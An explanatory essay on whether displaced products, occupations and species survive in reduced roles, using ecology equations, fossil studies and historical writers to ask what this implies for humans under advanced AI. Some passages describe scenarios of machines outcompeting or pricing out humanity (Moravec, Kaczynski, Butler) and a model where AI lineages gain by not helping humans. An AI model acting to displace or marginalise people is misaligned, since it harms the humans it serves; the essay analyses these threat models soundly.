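# Do industries and species that become obsolete survive in reduced roles, and what does that suggest about humans under advanced AI?

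## What does it mean to survive in a reduced role, and why ask it about humans?

Displaced incumbents are technologies, industries, occupations or species that have lost their main role to a stronger rival. Some vanish, while others survive for decades or far longer at a fraction of their old size. Biologists and economic historians have studied both outcomes, and since the 1860s a few writers have asked whether people might become displaced incumbents once machines outperform them. Today that question is about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people.

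Vinyl records survived after losing the mass market to cassettes, CDs and eventually streaming. *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue*, a release from RIAA, the trade association of American record companies, reports that 46.8 million vinyl records were sold in the US in 2025, for more than $1 billion. Vinyl made up about 9% of the $11.5 billion market, while streaming made up 82%.

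*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's account of a contrasting case, South America's marsupials. The continent once had marsupial counterparts of rats, deer and tigers, he wrote, but placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of them within a few thousand years of the isthmus of Panama rising. Moravec generalized that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". The fossil evidence is less clear-cut, but the story illustrates outright loss.

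An industry or species survives in a reduced role if it holds a much smaller place than before for a long time, without steady further decline. The length of time matters because a slow exit can look like a stable small role while it is happening. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* studies American farming between 1910 and 1960, when horses and tractors worked side by side for decades. An observer halfway through could have taken this for a lasting division of labour, but tractors were replacing horses. A brief recovery can also be mistaken for a stable role. Mehraj (2026), in *CDs make a comeback, boosting US recorded music revenue*, reports that US revenue from CDs jumped 58.6% in the first half of 2026, against 17.7% for vinyl. One good half-year is too short to establish a reduced role for CDs. The case for vinyl is much stronger, with nineteen straight years of growth by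 the end of 2025 and its first year above $1 billion since 1983, according to Music Week's report on the RIAA figures.

A displaced species or product survives only if it has a niche, meaning resources, conditions or customers that can sustain it. For vinyl, that presumably means buyers who want a record as an object and will pay for it even though they could stream the same songs. Those buyers have to spend enough to keep pressing plants running, much as a patch of forest has to feed enough animals for them to go on breeding.

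### What exactly survives

We can ask whether a kind of product, a firm, an occupation, a species or an individual survived, and the answers often differ within a single case. The economist Wassily Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), describes a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators that gradually installs automatic switchboards while the number of calls stays the same. After five or ten years the last operator leaves. The telephone call has survived as a product and the company may be richer than ever, but the occupation has gone from that exchange. The operators are still alive, and how they fare depends on what other work or income they can find.

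Horses had nearly the opposite outcome. The species is in no danger, and people still ride and race horses, but most working horses were not replaced with new ones.

Whether a species survives is a separate question from how many members it has and how well they live. Broiler chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people want to eat them, but most of them live for only a few weeks, in crowded sheds.

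### Three ways of losing

The most familiar way to lose is to be outcompeted. A rival takes the customers, food or work without having to attack the loser. Tractors replaced horses this way, as farmers stopped keeping animals that cost more than they earned.

Being consumed or killed is different because the stronger party acts directly on the weaker one, as a fox does on a rabbit or a butcher on a sheep. It wants the weaker one out of the way or wants its body.

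A species can also lose its habitat to another use. A farmer who clears a wood to plant maize destroys the woodpeckers' habitat without competing with them for insects or wishing them harm. The closest parallel in the older writing about machines is another passage of Moravec's that Joy quotes, in which robotic industries compete among themselves for matter, energy and space. Nobody in the passage is hostile to people, but the competition "incidentally" drives the prices of these things beyond human reach, until people can no longer afford to live.

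These distinctions matter because a defence against one threat can be useless against another. Working for less will hold off a competitor for a while, but it does nothing for a woodpecker when somebody else controls the trees. Being inedible protects an animal from being killed for food, but not from having its habitat ploughed. A secure claim to the ground, or a government willing to enforce one, protects a habitat, and Moravec himself thought that taxes on robot industry might support human populations in comfort "perhaps for a long while". The losses can also compound, since people who had first lost their wages to machines would be in a poor position to outbid those machines' owners for land and energy.

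### How people came to ask it about themselves

Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. The future novelist was then an English sheep farmer in the colony. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. He reasoned that people were making their own successors by continually improving their machines.

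Butler thought that once machines were supreme, people would be to them what the horse and the dog are to people. Humans would go on existing and would probably live better than in their present "wild state". Machines would look after people as a sensible farmer looks after livestock, because they need people to build, feed and mend them and to dispose of the dead ones. For comparison, he imagined every animal in Great Britain except man dying while no help could come from abroad. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thought machines without people would be as badly off or worse. He added that machines "cannot kill us and eat us as we do sheep".

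Butler's argument has two weaknesses. The first, which he saw himself, is that machines will depend on people only until they can reproduce without help. He noted that machines already helped make other machines and that people had every interest in taking this further. The second is his model of kindness. He believed that meat-eating had, on the whole, made farm animals happier, which is hard to defend given the conditions in broiler sheds. A farmer who depends on a species has a reason to keep it going, but not necessarily to keep each animal comfortable, because comfort may not be profitable.

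Butler wasn't recommending domestication. He closed by urging his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how much of this he meant. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave the argument to an imaginary author who calls the domestic future "dishonourable" and worries that many people seem inclined to accept it. This imaginary author objects to the rank people would hold, however comfortable they were.

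*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with Butler's sentence about kindness and examines it with a mathematical model of AI systems under natural selection. In the model, AI's dependence on humans is not enough to favour AI that helps them. If helpful AI makes the human population thrive, every AI lineage gains, including those that contributed nothing, so helping puts a lineage at a disadvantage. Helpful lineages gain an advantage only if people direct their own help, such as restoring systems after a failure, towards the AI that has benefited them. That incentive fades as AI becomes able to restore itself.

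Later writers changed the comparison. James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, compared people alongside AI to plants alongside animals, and Leontief chose the working horse. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on testimony to Congress, used horses and tractors to discuss how economists measure productivity. The 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus reprinted used them as a warning.

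Leontief argued that for two centuries machines had taken over physical effort and workers had moved on to guiding the machines, which demanded more thought and paid better, but that computers take over the thought as well. Any worker who follows specific instructions is in principle replaceable, so the role of human labour would shrink as the horse's had, which was "first diminished and then eliminated". He rejected the claim that a worker who loses one job must be able to find another, since nobody would say this of a horse. He also thought that accepting lower wages could only delay replacement, as cutting horses' oats could only delay their replacement by tractors, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far. He exempted one human faculty, creative imagination, but thought that only a relatively few outstanding people won general recognition for theirs.

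Workers resemble horses in these respects, but they also have political power. In a newsletter of April 1983, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), Leontief observed that getting rid of the horses had caused no political problem, "since horses don't vote". People can vote, and he expected them to use that power. He proposed shorter working hours and transfers of income from outside the labour market. His warning was therefore about paid work and who receives the proceeds of production. He wasn't predicting that people would die out, though he did remark that without new income policies everyone "would starve in Paradise".

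Leontief's prediction about jobs did not come true in the decades that followed. American unemployment was above 10% when he was writing, and Conversable Economist points to several later periods when it was 5.5% or lower, though it gives him more credit on inequality, which did grow. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) argues that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt, and that they want some things only other people can supply, such as a coach's encouragement or a live performance. Only the demand for things people alone can supply keeps anyone in paid work, while the other three differences concern how people might live without it.

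A more recent example shows why people are making the comparison again. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) defends his earlier remark about the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he once ran. He had said that, given a choice between twenty staff economists and today's AI systems, he would regretfully take the AI. He now thinks that about ten people with AI could do most of what a group of thirty-five did. He admits he may be wrong, and many of his former colleagues think he is. On his account, the council would survive comfortably but could lose most of its posts.

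### Two traps in reasoning from past cases

Survivors are easier to see than things that have vanished. A record shop stocks vinyl, CDs and perhaps a few cassettes, but no eight-track cartridges. If ninety of a hundred displaced products disappear, someone who judges by what is on sale will see only the ten survivors and may conclude that old things generally find a niche. This is survivorship bias. A writer who wants a warning makes the opposite error by picking a famous extinction. Moravec's "almost never" is a claim about frequency, but in the passage Joy quotes, he supports it with the marsupials and a passing mention of the species that humans have displaced. A study can avoid both errors by listing all the incumbents present when the rival arrived and tracking what happened to each.

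The same bias can arise over time. The number of horses in America kept rising after the telegraph and the railway had taken over some of their work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest that an observer in the early 1900s, looking at that record, might have coined a "lump of equine labor fallacy" to mock anyone who worried about the horse. The record was evidence about telegraphs and steam engines, but it was very little evidence about the internal combustion engine, which people had not yet used in place of horses on a large scale.

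The choice of unit can also mislead. In his letter to The Press, Butler forecast that watches might one day replace clocks entirely, leaving clocks as extinct as the early saurians. He was wrong, but if he had been right, someone counting clocks and watches separately would have recorded an extinction that someone counting timepieces would not. The unit matters for South America's marsupials too. The pouched "tigers" are gone, but dozens of species of opossum still live there.

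Broad categories survive more often for a purely arithmetical reason, which is that a group lasts as long as any one of its members does. If each of twenty kinds has a 10% chance of lasting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them lasts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same events then support "nine in ten die out" and "the group nearly always survives". (Real rivals tend to strike related kinds together, so the true figure for the group would usually be lower.)

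Arguments about people and horses depend more than they seem to on how jobs are counted. In *우리는 말(馬)이 아니다* ("We Are Not Horses"), a contributor to Kyunghyang Shinmun replied to Leontief in 2026 that the horse had a single job, pulling carriages, whereas people have thousands and can look for new ones. The point about looking for new work is fair, but the count is less secure. Horses also ploughed fields, hauled freight and carried riders, which is one job or several depending on who is counting, and a count coarse enough to make it one job would do the same for office work.

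Humanity is the broadest group whose survival we could ask about, and a small remnant would be enough to keep it going. Joy reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people, about a future in which a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. The human species would survive whether the elite exterminated the rest, lowered the birth rate until the rest died out, or kept them fed and occupied like domestic animals.

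## When can a weaker competitor coexist with a stronger one?

A remnant lasts only if it can replace its losses while living alongside the rival that displaced it. Ecologists can say fairly exactly when that is possible, at least for simple cases. They start from competitive exclusion, the loss of one of two competitors that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way. *Évolution du principe d'exclusion compétitive* (Lobry, 2025) traces the idea to the ornithologist Joseph Grinnell, who wrote in 1904 that when two species in a region have about the same food habits, one will crowd out the other. Grinnell inferred this from the distribution of chickadees along the Pacific coast. Thirty years later, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause observed competitive exclusion in test tubes.

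### Gause's test tubes

Gause worked with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature that eats bacteria. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he describes putting twenty *Paramecium caudatum* and twenty of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia* into a tube of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria. Each day he spun the tube to sink the animals, then replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid and a new dose of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of the population each day to count it. Other tubes held one species alone.

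Alone, each species grew and then levelled off. In the tubes with the least food, *P. aurelia* stopped at about 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at about 64. Together, they both grew for five days, until they were eating all the food and the tube held roughly 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. They coexisted only temporarily, as the *P. caudatum* population kept shrinking until none were left. In further experiments, one species also completely displaced the other.

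Which species wins can depend on what is in the tube. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster under their conditions, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Gause attributed *P. aurelia*'s advantage in the earlier tubes to the bacterium he had used as food, whose waste held *P. caudatum* back.

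Gause also found a pair that could live together. In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), he reports that *P. aurelia* formed a stable mixture with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, on a diet of bacteria and yeast. *P. aurelia* made more use of the bacteria floating in the upper liquid, and *P. bursaria* made more use of the yeast that settled on the bottom, although both could live anywhere in the tube. If there were too many of one species, the mixture returned to its usual proportions, within limits. A Macmillan textbook passage, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, names *P. caudatum*, the species that died out alongside *P. aurelia*, as the partner that survived with *P. bursaria*.

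### The equations

Gause analysed his results with equations based on the work of the mathematician Vito Volterra and of Alfred Lotka, a chemist by training. Call the weaker species 1 and the stronger species 2. Then:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The terms r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when there is plenty of room. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest population of each species that the environment can support indefinitely when the other is absent. The coefficients a₁₂ and a₂₁ measure how much the species overlap. One member of species 2 takes up as much of species 1's room as a₁₂ members of species 1 would, and a₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way.

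These overlaps can be very unequal, and they needn't involve food. When Gause grew two yeasts together with little air, a given volume of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* about three times as much as the same volume of *Saccharomyces* did. *Saccharomyces* held back *Schizosaccharomyces* only about 0.4 times as much as an equal volume of *Schizosaccharomyces* did. The main reason was alcohol, which stopped both yeasts from growing and which *Schizosaccharomyces* produced in larger amounts. With more air, the effect of *Schizosaccharomyces* on *Saccharomyces* fell from about three to 1.25.

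To see whether the weaker species can last, suppose that it has become very rare and the stronger one has filled the environment. N₁ is then close to zero, N₂ is close to K₂, and the first equation becomes approximately

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁)

The weaker species recovers if this is positive, which requires **K₁ > a₁₂K₂**. Its capacity has to be larger than the room that a full population of the rival takes from it. The same reasoning for the stronger species gives **K₂ > a₂₁K₁**. If both conditions hold, each species increases whenever it is rare, so neither can eliminate the other. Their numbers settle where both growth rates are zero:

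N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

If only one condition holds, the species that meets it wins. If both inequalities are reversed, the winner depends on the starting numbers.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in either condition, so breeding quickly doesn't in itself protect a species. It mattered in Gause's tubes because he removed animals every day. He estimated the overlaps between *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* from how much food each needed, which assumes that they used the same food in the same way. With his estimates of 0.61 and 1.64, both conditions are almost exact ties, since 0.61 × 105 is about 64 and 1.64 × 64 is about 105. The daily removal broke the tie because *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, so each time it regained what it had lost and took a little of its rival's share.

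### How a small overlap becomes fatal

Suppose the environment can support 100 of the weaker species alone or 1,000 of the stronger alone. Each member of the stronger species takes a twentieth of the room that a member of the weaker one needs (a₁₂ = 0.05), and each member of the weaker takes half the room that a member of the stronger needs (a₂₁ = 0.5). Both conditions for coexistence hold, since 100 is more than 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and 1,000 is more than 0.5 × 100 = 50. The weaker species settles at 50/0.975, or about 51, and the stronger at 950/0.975, or about 974. The weaker species therefore survives in a reduced role, with about half the numbers it would have alone, and can stay at that level indefinitely.

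Now let the stronger species' capacity grow while everything else stays the same.

| Capacity of the stronger species (K₂) | Weaker species settles near | Stronger species settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 | 974 |
| 1,500 | 26 | 1,487 |
| 1,900 | 5 | 1,897 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

At a population of 2,000, the stronger species takes 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 units of room, which is all the weaker one had. This happens only because the stronger species has grown in number. The weaker species is no worse at what it does, and each member of the stronger species takes no more room from it than before.

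In general, the weaker species can survive only while its rival's capacity is less than 1/a₁₂ times its own. The limit is twenty times if the overlap (a₁₂) is 0.05, and a hundred times if it is 0.01. Halving the overlap doubles the limit, so the weaker species can survive one more doubling of its rival's capacity. If that capacity keeps doubling, the weaker species eventually dies out unless the overlap is zero.

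This depends heavily on the overlap staying the same as the rival grows. If the extra thousand lived somewhere the weaker species never goes, the average overlap would fall to 0.025 and the weaker species would stay near 51. So where a rival grows matters, as well as how much. Losing habitat has the same effect as facing a larger rival. If the weaker species lost half its habitat, K₁ would fall to 50 and the stronger species' original population would be enough to drive it extinct.

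### Being different and being good enough

The inequalities combine the difference between the competitors' niches with the difference in their abilities. The ecologist Peter Chesson separated the two. In this model, niche overlap is ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁). The weaker species' relative competitive ability is (K₁/K₂) × √(a₂₁/a₁₂), which compares the two capacities and adjusts for how strongly each species affects the other. The two coexist if this ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ. Less niche overlap widens that range, so the weaker species can survive a larger gap in ability.

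In the example, ρ is about 0.16. The ratio is about 0.32 when K₂ is 1,000, which is inside the range, but it falls to 0.16, the edge of the range, when K₂ reaches 2,000. A small overlap alone is therefore not enough. Lobry gives the rule for coexistence as a comparison of products, which here means that a₁₂a₂₁ must be less than 1. The product is 0.025 in both versions of the example, yet the weaker species dies out in one of them. Coexistence requires both K₁ > a₁₂K₂ and K₂ > a₂₁K₁, which together mean that each species holds back its own growth proportionally more than it holds back the other's.

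Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity*, distinguishes "stabilizing" mechanisms, such as eating different food, which strengthen competition within a species relative to competition between species, from "equalizing" mechanisms, which reduce the gap in ability. Stable coexistence requires stabilizing mechanisms, and equalizing ones help by leaving a smaller gap to offset. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) likewise shows algebraically that even when two species are equal in ability, their coexistence still depends on the competition coefficients. A weaker competitor that does the same thing as its rival can therefore delay its exclusion by becoming more efficient, but to be secure it needs some difference in what it lives on.

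How different a weaker competitor must be to coexist with a stronger one depends on the fitness gap between them. *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation* (2023) models five species competing for two resources. Lowering one species' death rate, and so raising its fitness, eventually drove out two of the others and left it coexisting with a third. The paper also concludes that a new species will not cause large-scale extinction if it is sufficiently distinct and has no special advantage in what it consumes. But that conclusion applies to a newcomer whose fitness is of the same order of magnitude as that of the existing species.

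Related species often live side by side in nature, and Lobry quotes the ecologist P. J. den Boer, who proposed in 1986 to replace the exclusion principle with a "coexistence principle". The two ideas conflict less than this suggests, because a stronger competitor excludes a weaker one only when their niches are similar enough for the difference in ability to determine the outcome. Niches can differ in ways that are easy to miss. Girel and Richard (*Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, 2026) prove that two competitors can coexist stably on a single resource by specializing on different ages of it, as when one predator eats young prey and another eats adults.

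Competitors can also coexist by doing well at different times. *Global Continuation of Stable Periodic Orbits in Systems of Competing Predators* (Church, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that two predators can live on one prey species if the prey's numbers rise and fall in a regular cycle. In the paper's example, one predator can survive on slightly scarcer prey, and the other grows faster when prey is plentiful. The cycle in which all three species persist exists only when the prey's carrying capacity is between about 93 and 126.

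### Refuges and disturbance

A refuge is a place that the weaker species can use and the stronger one can't. It protects the weaker species from competitors, since the two don't overlap there, and it can also protect against predators. Gause tested a refuge from predators with *Didinium*, a microbe that eats *Paramecium*. In clear liquid, the *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When there was sediment at the bottom where *Paramecium* could hide out of reach, the *Didinium* in some tubes ate the exposed *Paramecium* and died out, and the hidden survivors then repopulated the tube.

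The refuge did not always protect the prey. Gause put five *Paramecium* and three *Didinium* into each of thirty tubes with sediment. After two days, the predators had eaten all the prey in four tubes, and both species were still alive in the other twenty-six. Gause attributed such differences to chance, which matters more when there are only a few individuals. In *Coexistence in laboratory populations of Paramecium aurelia and its predator Didinium nasutum*, Luckinbill (1973) instead added methyl cellulose to the water so that predator and prey met less often. The two species lasted longer together, but their numbers swung more and more widely.

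Disturbance, such as fire, flood or a hard winter, can prevent exclusion by reducing the stronger species' numbers before it has finished taking over. Whether this helps the weaker species depends on which species recovers faster. In the earlier case, K₂ is 2,000 and the weaker species dies out. Suppose storms now remove both species at an average rate of 0.1 a year. If the weaker species' growth rate is 2 a year and the stronger one's is 0.5, the storms reduce their effective capacities to 95 and 1,600. The stronger species then takes up only 80 units of room, and the weaker one recovers to about 15. If the growth rates are swapped, the storms harm the weaker species, much as Gause's daily sampling harmed *P. caudatum*.

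Changing conditions can help a weaker competitor survive even when they kill nothing. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) quotes the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson's 1961 suggestion that so many kinds of plankton coexist because conditions keep changing before any of them can outcompete the rest. Each species may also need a way to carry its gains from good seasons through bad ones, for example as seeds or long-lived adults. Ecologists call this the storage effect.

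### What the equations leave out

The competition equations leave out predation. A population of 51 that could survive alongside a competitor may still be small enough for hunters or disease to wipe out. In a passage that Lobry quotes, Lotka gave a similar warning about his model of one species feeding on another, saying that a species its enemy cannot exterminate may still become so scarce that something else wipes it out. The competition equations also allow fractions of an animal. When K₂ is 1,980, they give a stable population of about one, which would not be safe in practice.

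The equations also leave out deliberate protection. The stronger party can't choose to limit its own numbers, set aside land or feed the weaker one to keep it alive. Any of these could sustain a species that fails the test, for as long as the protection lasts. The equations don't let the parties help each other either, which Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI does.

For a comparison with technology, the model's most serious limitation is that it treats the overlap, a₁₂, as fixed. Overlap can change with conditions, as it did when Gause gave his yeasts more air, but a rival that can redesign itself might also increase it deliberately by finding the resources the weaker party still depends on and learning to use them. In the example, raising a₁₂ from 0.05 to 0.1 excludes the weaker species even if K₂ stays the same.

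### What carries over to products and firms

The test of whether something can grow when it is rare also works well for products. A product passes if it could still win enough customers to cover its costs after losing nearly all its sales, with its rival everywhere. Vinyl has passed something close to this test, since its sales kept growing while streaming took over most of the market. A weaker product also needs to differ from its rival. A small cheese shop that sells the same cheddar as the supermarket at a higher price is like *P. caudatum*, and cutting its costs will only help until the supermarket cuts its own. If it sells cheeses that the supermarket doesn't stock, it has a source of sales comparable to the yeast at the bottom of the tube.

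The smooth decline in the table carries over less well to products and firms. A species can dwindle to a handful and recover, but a factory has to pay rent and wages however little it sells, so a product may disappear while thousands of people still want it. However, someone can revive a product from drawings, and a firm excluded from one market can survive by moving into another.

Firms and workers also trade with their rivals, which *Paramecium* cannot do. A producer who is worse at everything may still find buyers through comparative advantage, by making whatever requires it to give up the least other output. A stronger industry can also raise or lower the weaker one's capacity, K₁. K₁ rises if the stronger industry makes customers richer and they spend more on old-fashioned things. If it instead bids up the price of the land, energy or materials that both industries need, K₁ falls, and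 the cheese shop could lose its premises to higher rent even if it kept all its customers.

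## What does the fossil record show about groups overtaken by rivals?

The competition equations describe two species sharing one environment, while fossils cover whole clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the flowering plants) over tens or hundreds of millions of years. Fossils also include extinct groups, which a survey of living species leaves out. But they rarely show why a group declined. Rock layers can show one kind of shellfish becoming scarce as another became common, but not whether the two ever needed the same part of the seabed.

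### How palaeontologists look for competition

The traditional evidence that one clade outcompeted another is a graph in which the first dwindles while the second grows. A change in climate that harmed one clade and helped the other would produce the same pattern.

Newer studies therefore estimate how often new species or genera appear in each clade (the origination rate) and how often existing ones disappear (the extinction rate). If a rival is causing a clade's decline, the clade's extinction rate should rise, or its origination rate should fall, as the rival becomes more diverse. Researchers fit models in which these rates depend on the rival's diversity, temperature or other conditions, and compare how well each model matches the fossil record.

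Researchers also have to allow for missing fossils. The oldest known fossil of a genus is almost always younger than the genus itself, and the youngest usually dates from before the genus died out. The gap can be very long for a group in a reduced role, because rare animals leave few fossils. Coelacanths, a group of large fish, seemed to have died out with the dinosaurs until a trawler caught a living one off South Africa in 1938.

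Even a good statistical match is circumstantial evidence. Liow and Quental (2025), in *Biotic interactions and their consequences for macroevolution*, point out that fossils usually give little direct evidence of how species interacted, and that continental and global studies often don't check whether the supposed rivals lived in the same places and used the same resources. Researchers generally pick a pair of clades because their anatomy or living relatives suggest a similar way of life, so the result depends on that choice being right.

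### Brachiopods and bivalves

Brachiopods look like clams, with two shells, and also filter food from seawater, but they belong to a different phylum. They were among the most common animals on the seabed before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago. Today, bivalves such as clams, mussels and oysters are far more diverse. The naturalist Louis Agassiz took this contrast as proof that clams were generally superior, and textbooks long described bivalves as gradually outcompeting brachiopods.

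In *Clams and brachiopods* (1980), Gould and Calloway counted the genera of both groups and plotted the spans before and after the Permian extinction separately. Within each span, the two counts tended to rise and fall together, whereas gradual replacement should have made brachiopods fall as clams rose. Clams increased overall in each span, and brachiopods stayed roughly level. The big change came in the Permian extinction, which hit brachiopods much harder than clams. Gould and Calloway called the groups "ships that pass in the night". They conceded that some of the shared rise and fall might reflect how much rock of each age survives, since more rock yields more fossils of both groups.

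Lee Hsiang Liow, Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik challenged this in a 2015 paper whose title described bivalves and brachiopods as "more than ships that pass in the night". They used a statistical method that tests whether changes in one rate precede changes in another. They found that bivalve extinctions seemed to lead to the appearance of new brachiopods, as one would expect if bivalves had been holding brachiopods back.

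The largest recent test supports the older view. In *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) started with about 179,000 bivalve fossil records from 2,484 genera and 153,000 brachiopod records from 3,427 genera, then corrected and dated those from the Permian to the Jurassic in more detail. In the Permian extinction, the brachiopods' extinction rate was almost double the bivalves'. Several entire brachiopod orders disappeared, while the main groups of bivalves survived.

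Guo and colleagues also found that new genera of both brachiopods and bivalves appeared less often when bivalves were more diverse. The brachiopod pattern alone could suggest competition, but they think both patterns come from the aftermath of mass extinctions, when diversity is low and all sorts of animals produce new genera quickly. The link between bivalve diversity and new brachiopod genera disappeared in periods without a mass extinction. Guo and colleagues make a similar objection to the 2015 result, since by the same method, brachiopod extinctions also appeared to lead to new brachiopods. A disaster that struck both groups could explain all of these patterns.

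Heat may explain more of the difference than competition does. The sea became extremely hot after the Permian extinction. Bivalves began to recover at once, whereas brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mostly as the water cooled. The brachiopod orders that survived or arose later regained their Permian level of diversity by the Middle to Late Jurassic, while living alongside many bivalves.

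Individual bivalves may still have harmed individual brachiopods. Guo and colleagues cite cage experiments in which mussels raised the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. They argue that such local losses don't show up in the long-term rates, partly because predators and disturbance usually keep one species from driving out another, and partly because where larvae settle depends on chance. Brachiopods still outnumber bivalves in some parts of the sea.

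A more serious gap is that the detailed test of causes ends with the Jurassic. Much of today's difference arose later, when bivalves diversified rapidly and brachiopods did not, and Guo and colleagues leave open why brachiopods failed to diversify. Predators may have restricted where brachiopods could live. Large brachiopods disappeared from shallow tropical seas independently in both major surviving orders, and Harper and Peck (2024), in *The demise of large tropical brachiopods and the Mesozoic marine revolution*, think the spread of shell-crushing predators best explains this loss. Guo and colleagues found only mixed evidence that predators reduced the number of brachiopod genera, but a group can keep its genera while losing its largest members and its warmest habitats.

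### Conifers and flowering plants

The case for competition is stronger for conifers, such as pines, spruces and firs. Conifers dominated many forests in the Triassic and Jurassic, before flowering plants spread. Condamine, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *The rise of angiosperms pushed conifers to decline during global cooling*, tested whether flowering plants (angiosperms), climate or the passage of time best explained the conifers' later losses. They used fossils and family trees of living species, with branching dates estimated from DNA. Conifer extinction rose sharply between 110 and 100 million years ago, as flowering plants were diversifying, and has stayed high since.

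The fossil analysis gives the stronger support. In the supplementary results of Condamine and colleagues, the estimated effect of flowering-plant diversity on conifer extinction lies between 0.72 and 1.05, well above zero. The estimated effect on the origination of new conifers lies between −1.55 and 0.01, so there may be no effect. Cooler periods also had more conifer extinction, but the sizes of the temperature and flowering-plant effects can't be compared directly because they are in different units.

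The family trees are much less decisive. The researchers compared models using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with added complexity, so lower is better. The best flowering-plant model scored 3,559.0, the best temperature model 3,561.1, and a model in which nothing changed 3,561.5. By the usual interpretation, these scores favour flowering plants over no change by only about three and a half to one. On a more recent family tree, the odds were a little over five to one. The trees also provide little basis for choosing between a model in which flowering plants drove conifer species extinct and one in which they slowed the formation of new conifer species.

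Condamine and colleagues tested the obvious alternatives, and competition is a reasonable interpretation of their results, but flowering plants took over the world only once. Any other influence on conifers that grew over the same hundred million years would also match the conifers' decline, whether or not anyone has measured it, and more fossils won't necessarily solve this problem.

Flowering plants took over slowly and unevenly. *The stepwise rise of angiosperm-dominated terrestrial ecosystems*, a review of the fossil evidence, describes a site in what is now Colombia from the last few million years of the Cretaceous. Flowering plants were already the most varied group there, yet conifers of the monkey-puzzle family seem to have dominated the open canopy. Counting species alone would therefore make the takeover look complete while conifers still held most of the space.

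The same distinction applies today. *Gymnosperm Resprouting* reports about 600 living conifer species and more than 350,000 flowering plants, but conifers still cover much of North America and Eurasia. Birks (2020), in *Angiosperms versus gymnosperms in the Cretaceous*, notes that conifers often grow in cold places, at high elevations and on poor or shallow soils. They have not simply retreated north, since the tropical islands of New Caledonia have 43 conifer species and all of Europe has 41.

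Whether conifers have a stable reduced role depends on whether one measures it by species or by area. Botany One's *Flowering plants spelled the end of gymnosperm dominance* reports that conifer extinction has outpaced the formation of new species during the past 66 million years. By number of species, then, conifers fail the test of lasting without steady further decline, at least on a geological timescale. They look much more secure by the area they cover.

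Modern conifers fared better than most other seed plants without flowers, but not every conifer family survived. *Insights on the persistence of pines (Pinus species) in the Late Cretaceous* lists two groups that died out, the Bennettitales, which resembled cycads, and a conifer family called the Cheirolepidiaceae.

### Groups that found a place in the rival's world

Ferns, by contrast, may have benefited from the spread of flowering plants, even though fern fossils become much scarcer in the Cretaceous. In 2004 Harald Schneider and colleagues combined DNA from living ferns with the limited fossil evidence for dating them. As Birks recounts, they found that the group containing more than 80% of today's true ferns diversified after the main expansion of flowering plants. The new forests may have provided habitats that suited them.

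Birks also describes a 2017 study by Samuli Lehtonen and colleagues that covered 400 million years of ferns and their allies. It found that climate and geological change accounted for extinctions, that new species appeared when suitable habitats became available, and that the diversity of flowering plants had a negligible effect. This counts against the idea that flowering plants drove out the older ferns, and it does not directly support the idea that they led to the newer ones. However, the diversity of flowering plants is a poor measure of how much shade or damp bark a forest offers. The ferns that flourish today are mostly different kinds from those that were abundant before, and the broad group lasted because some members took up a new way of life.

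Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen faced a harsher change. Oxygen began to accumulate in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, as a waste product of photosynthetic bacteria. It poisoned these microbes at the sunlit surface, much as alcohol poisoned one of Gause's yeasts, but across the whole planet. Their descendants still live in airless mud, waterlogged soil and deep sediments. Well over a billion years later, oxygen also made animals possible, and some of the descendants now live in animal guts.

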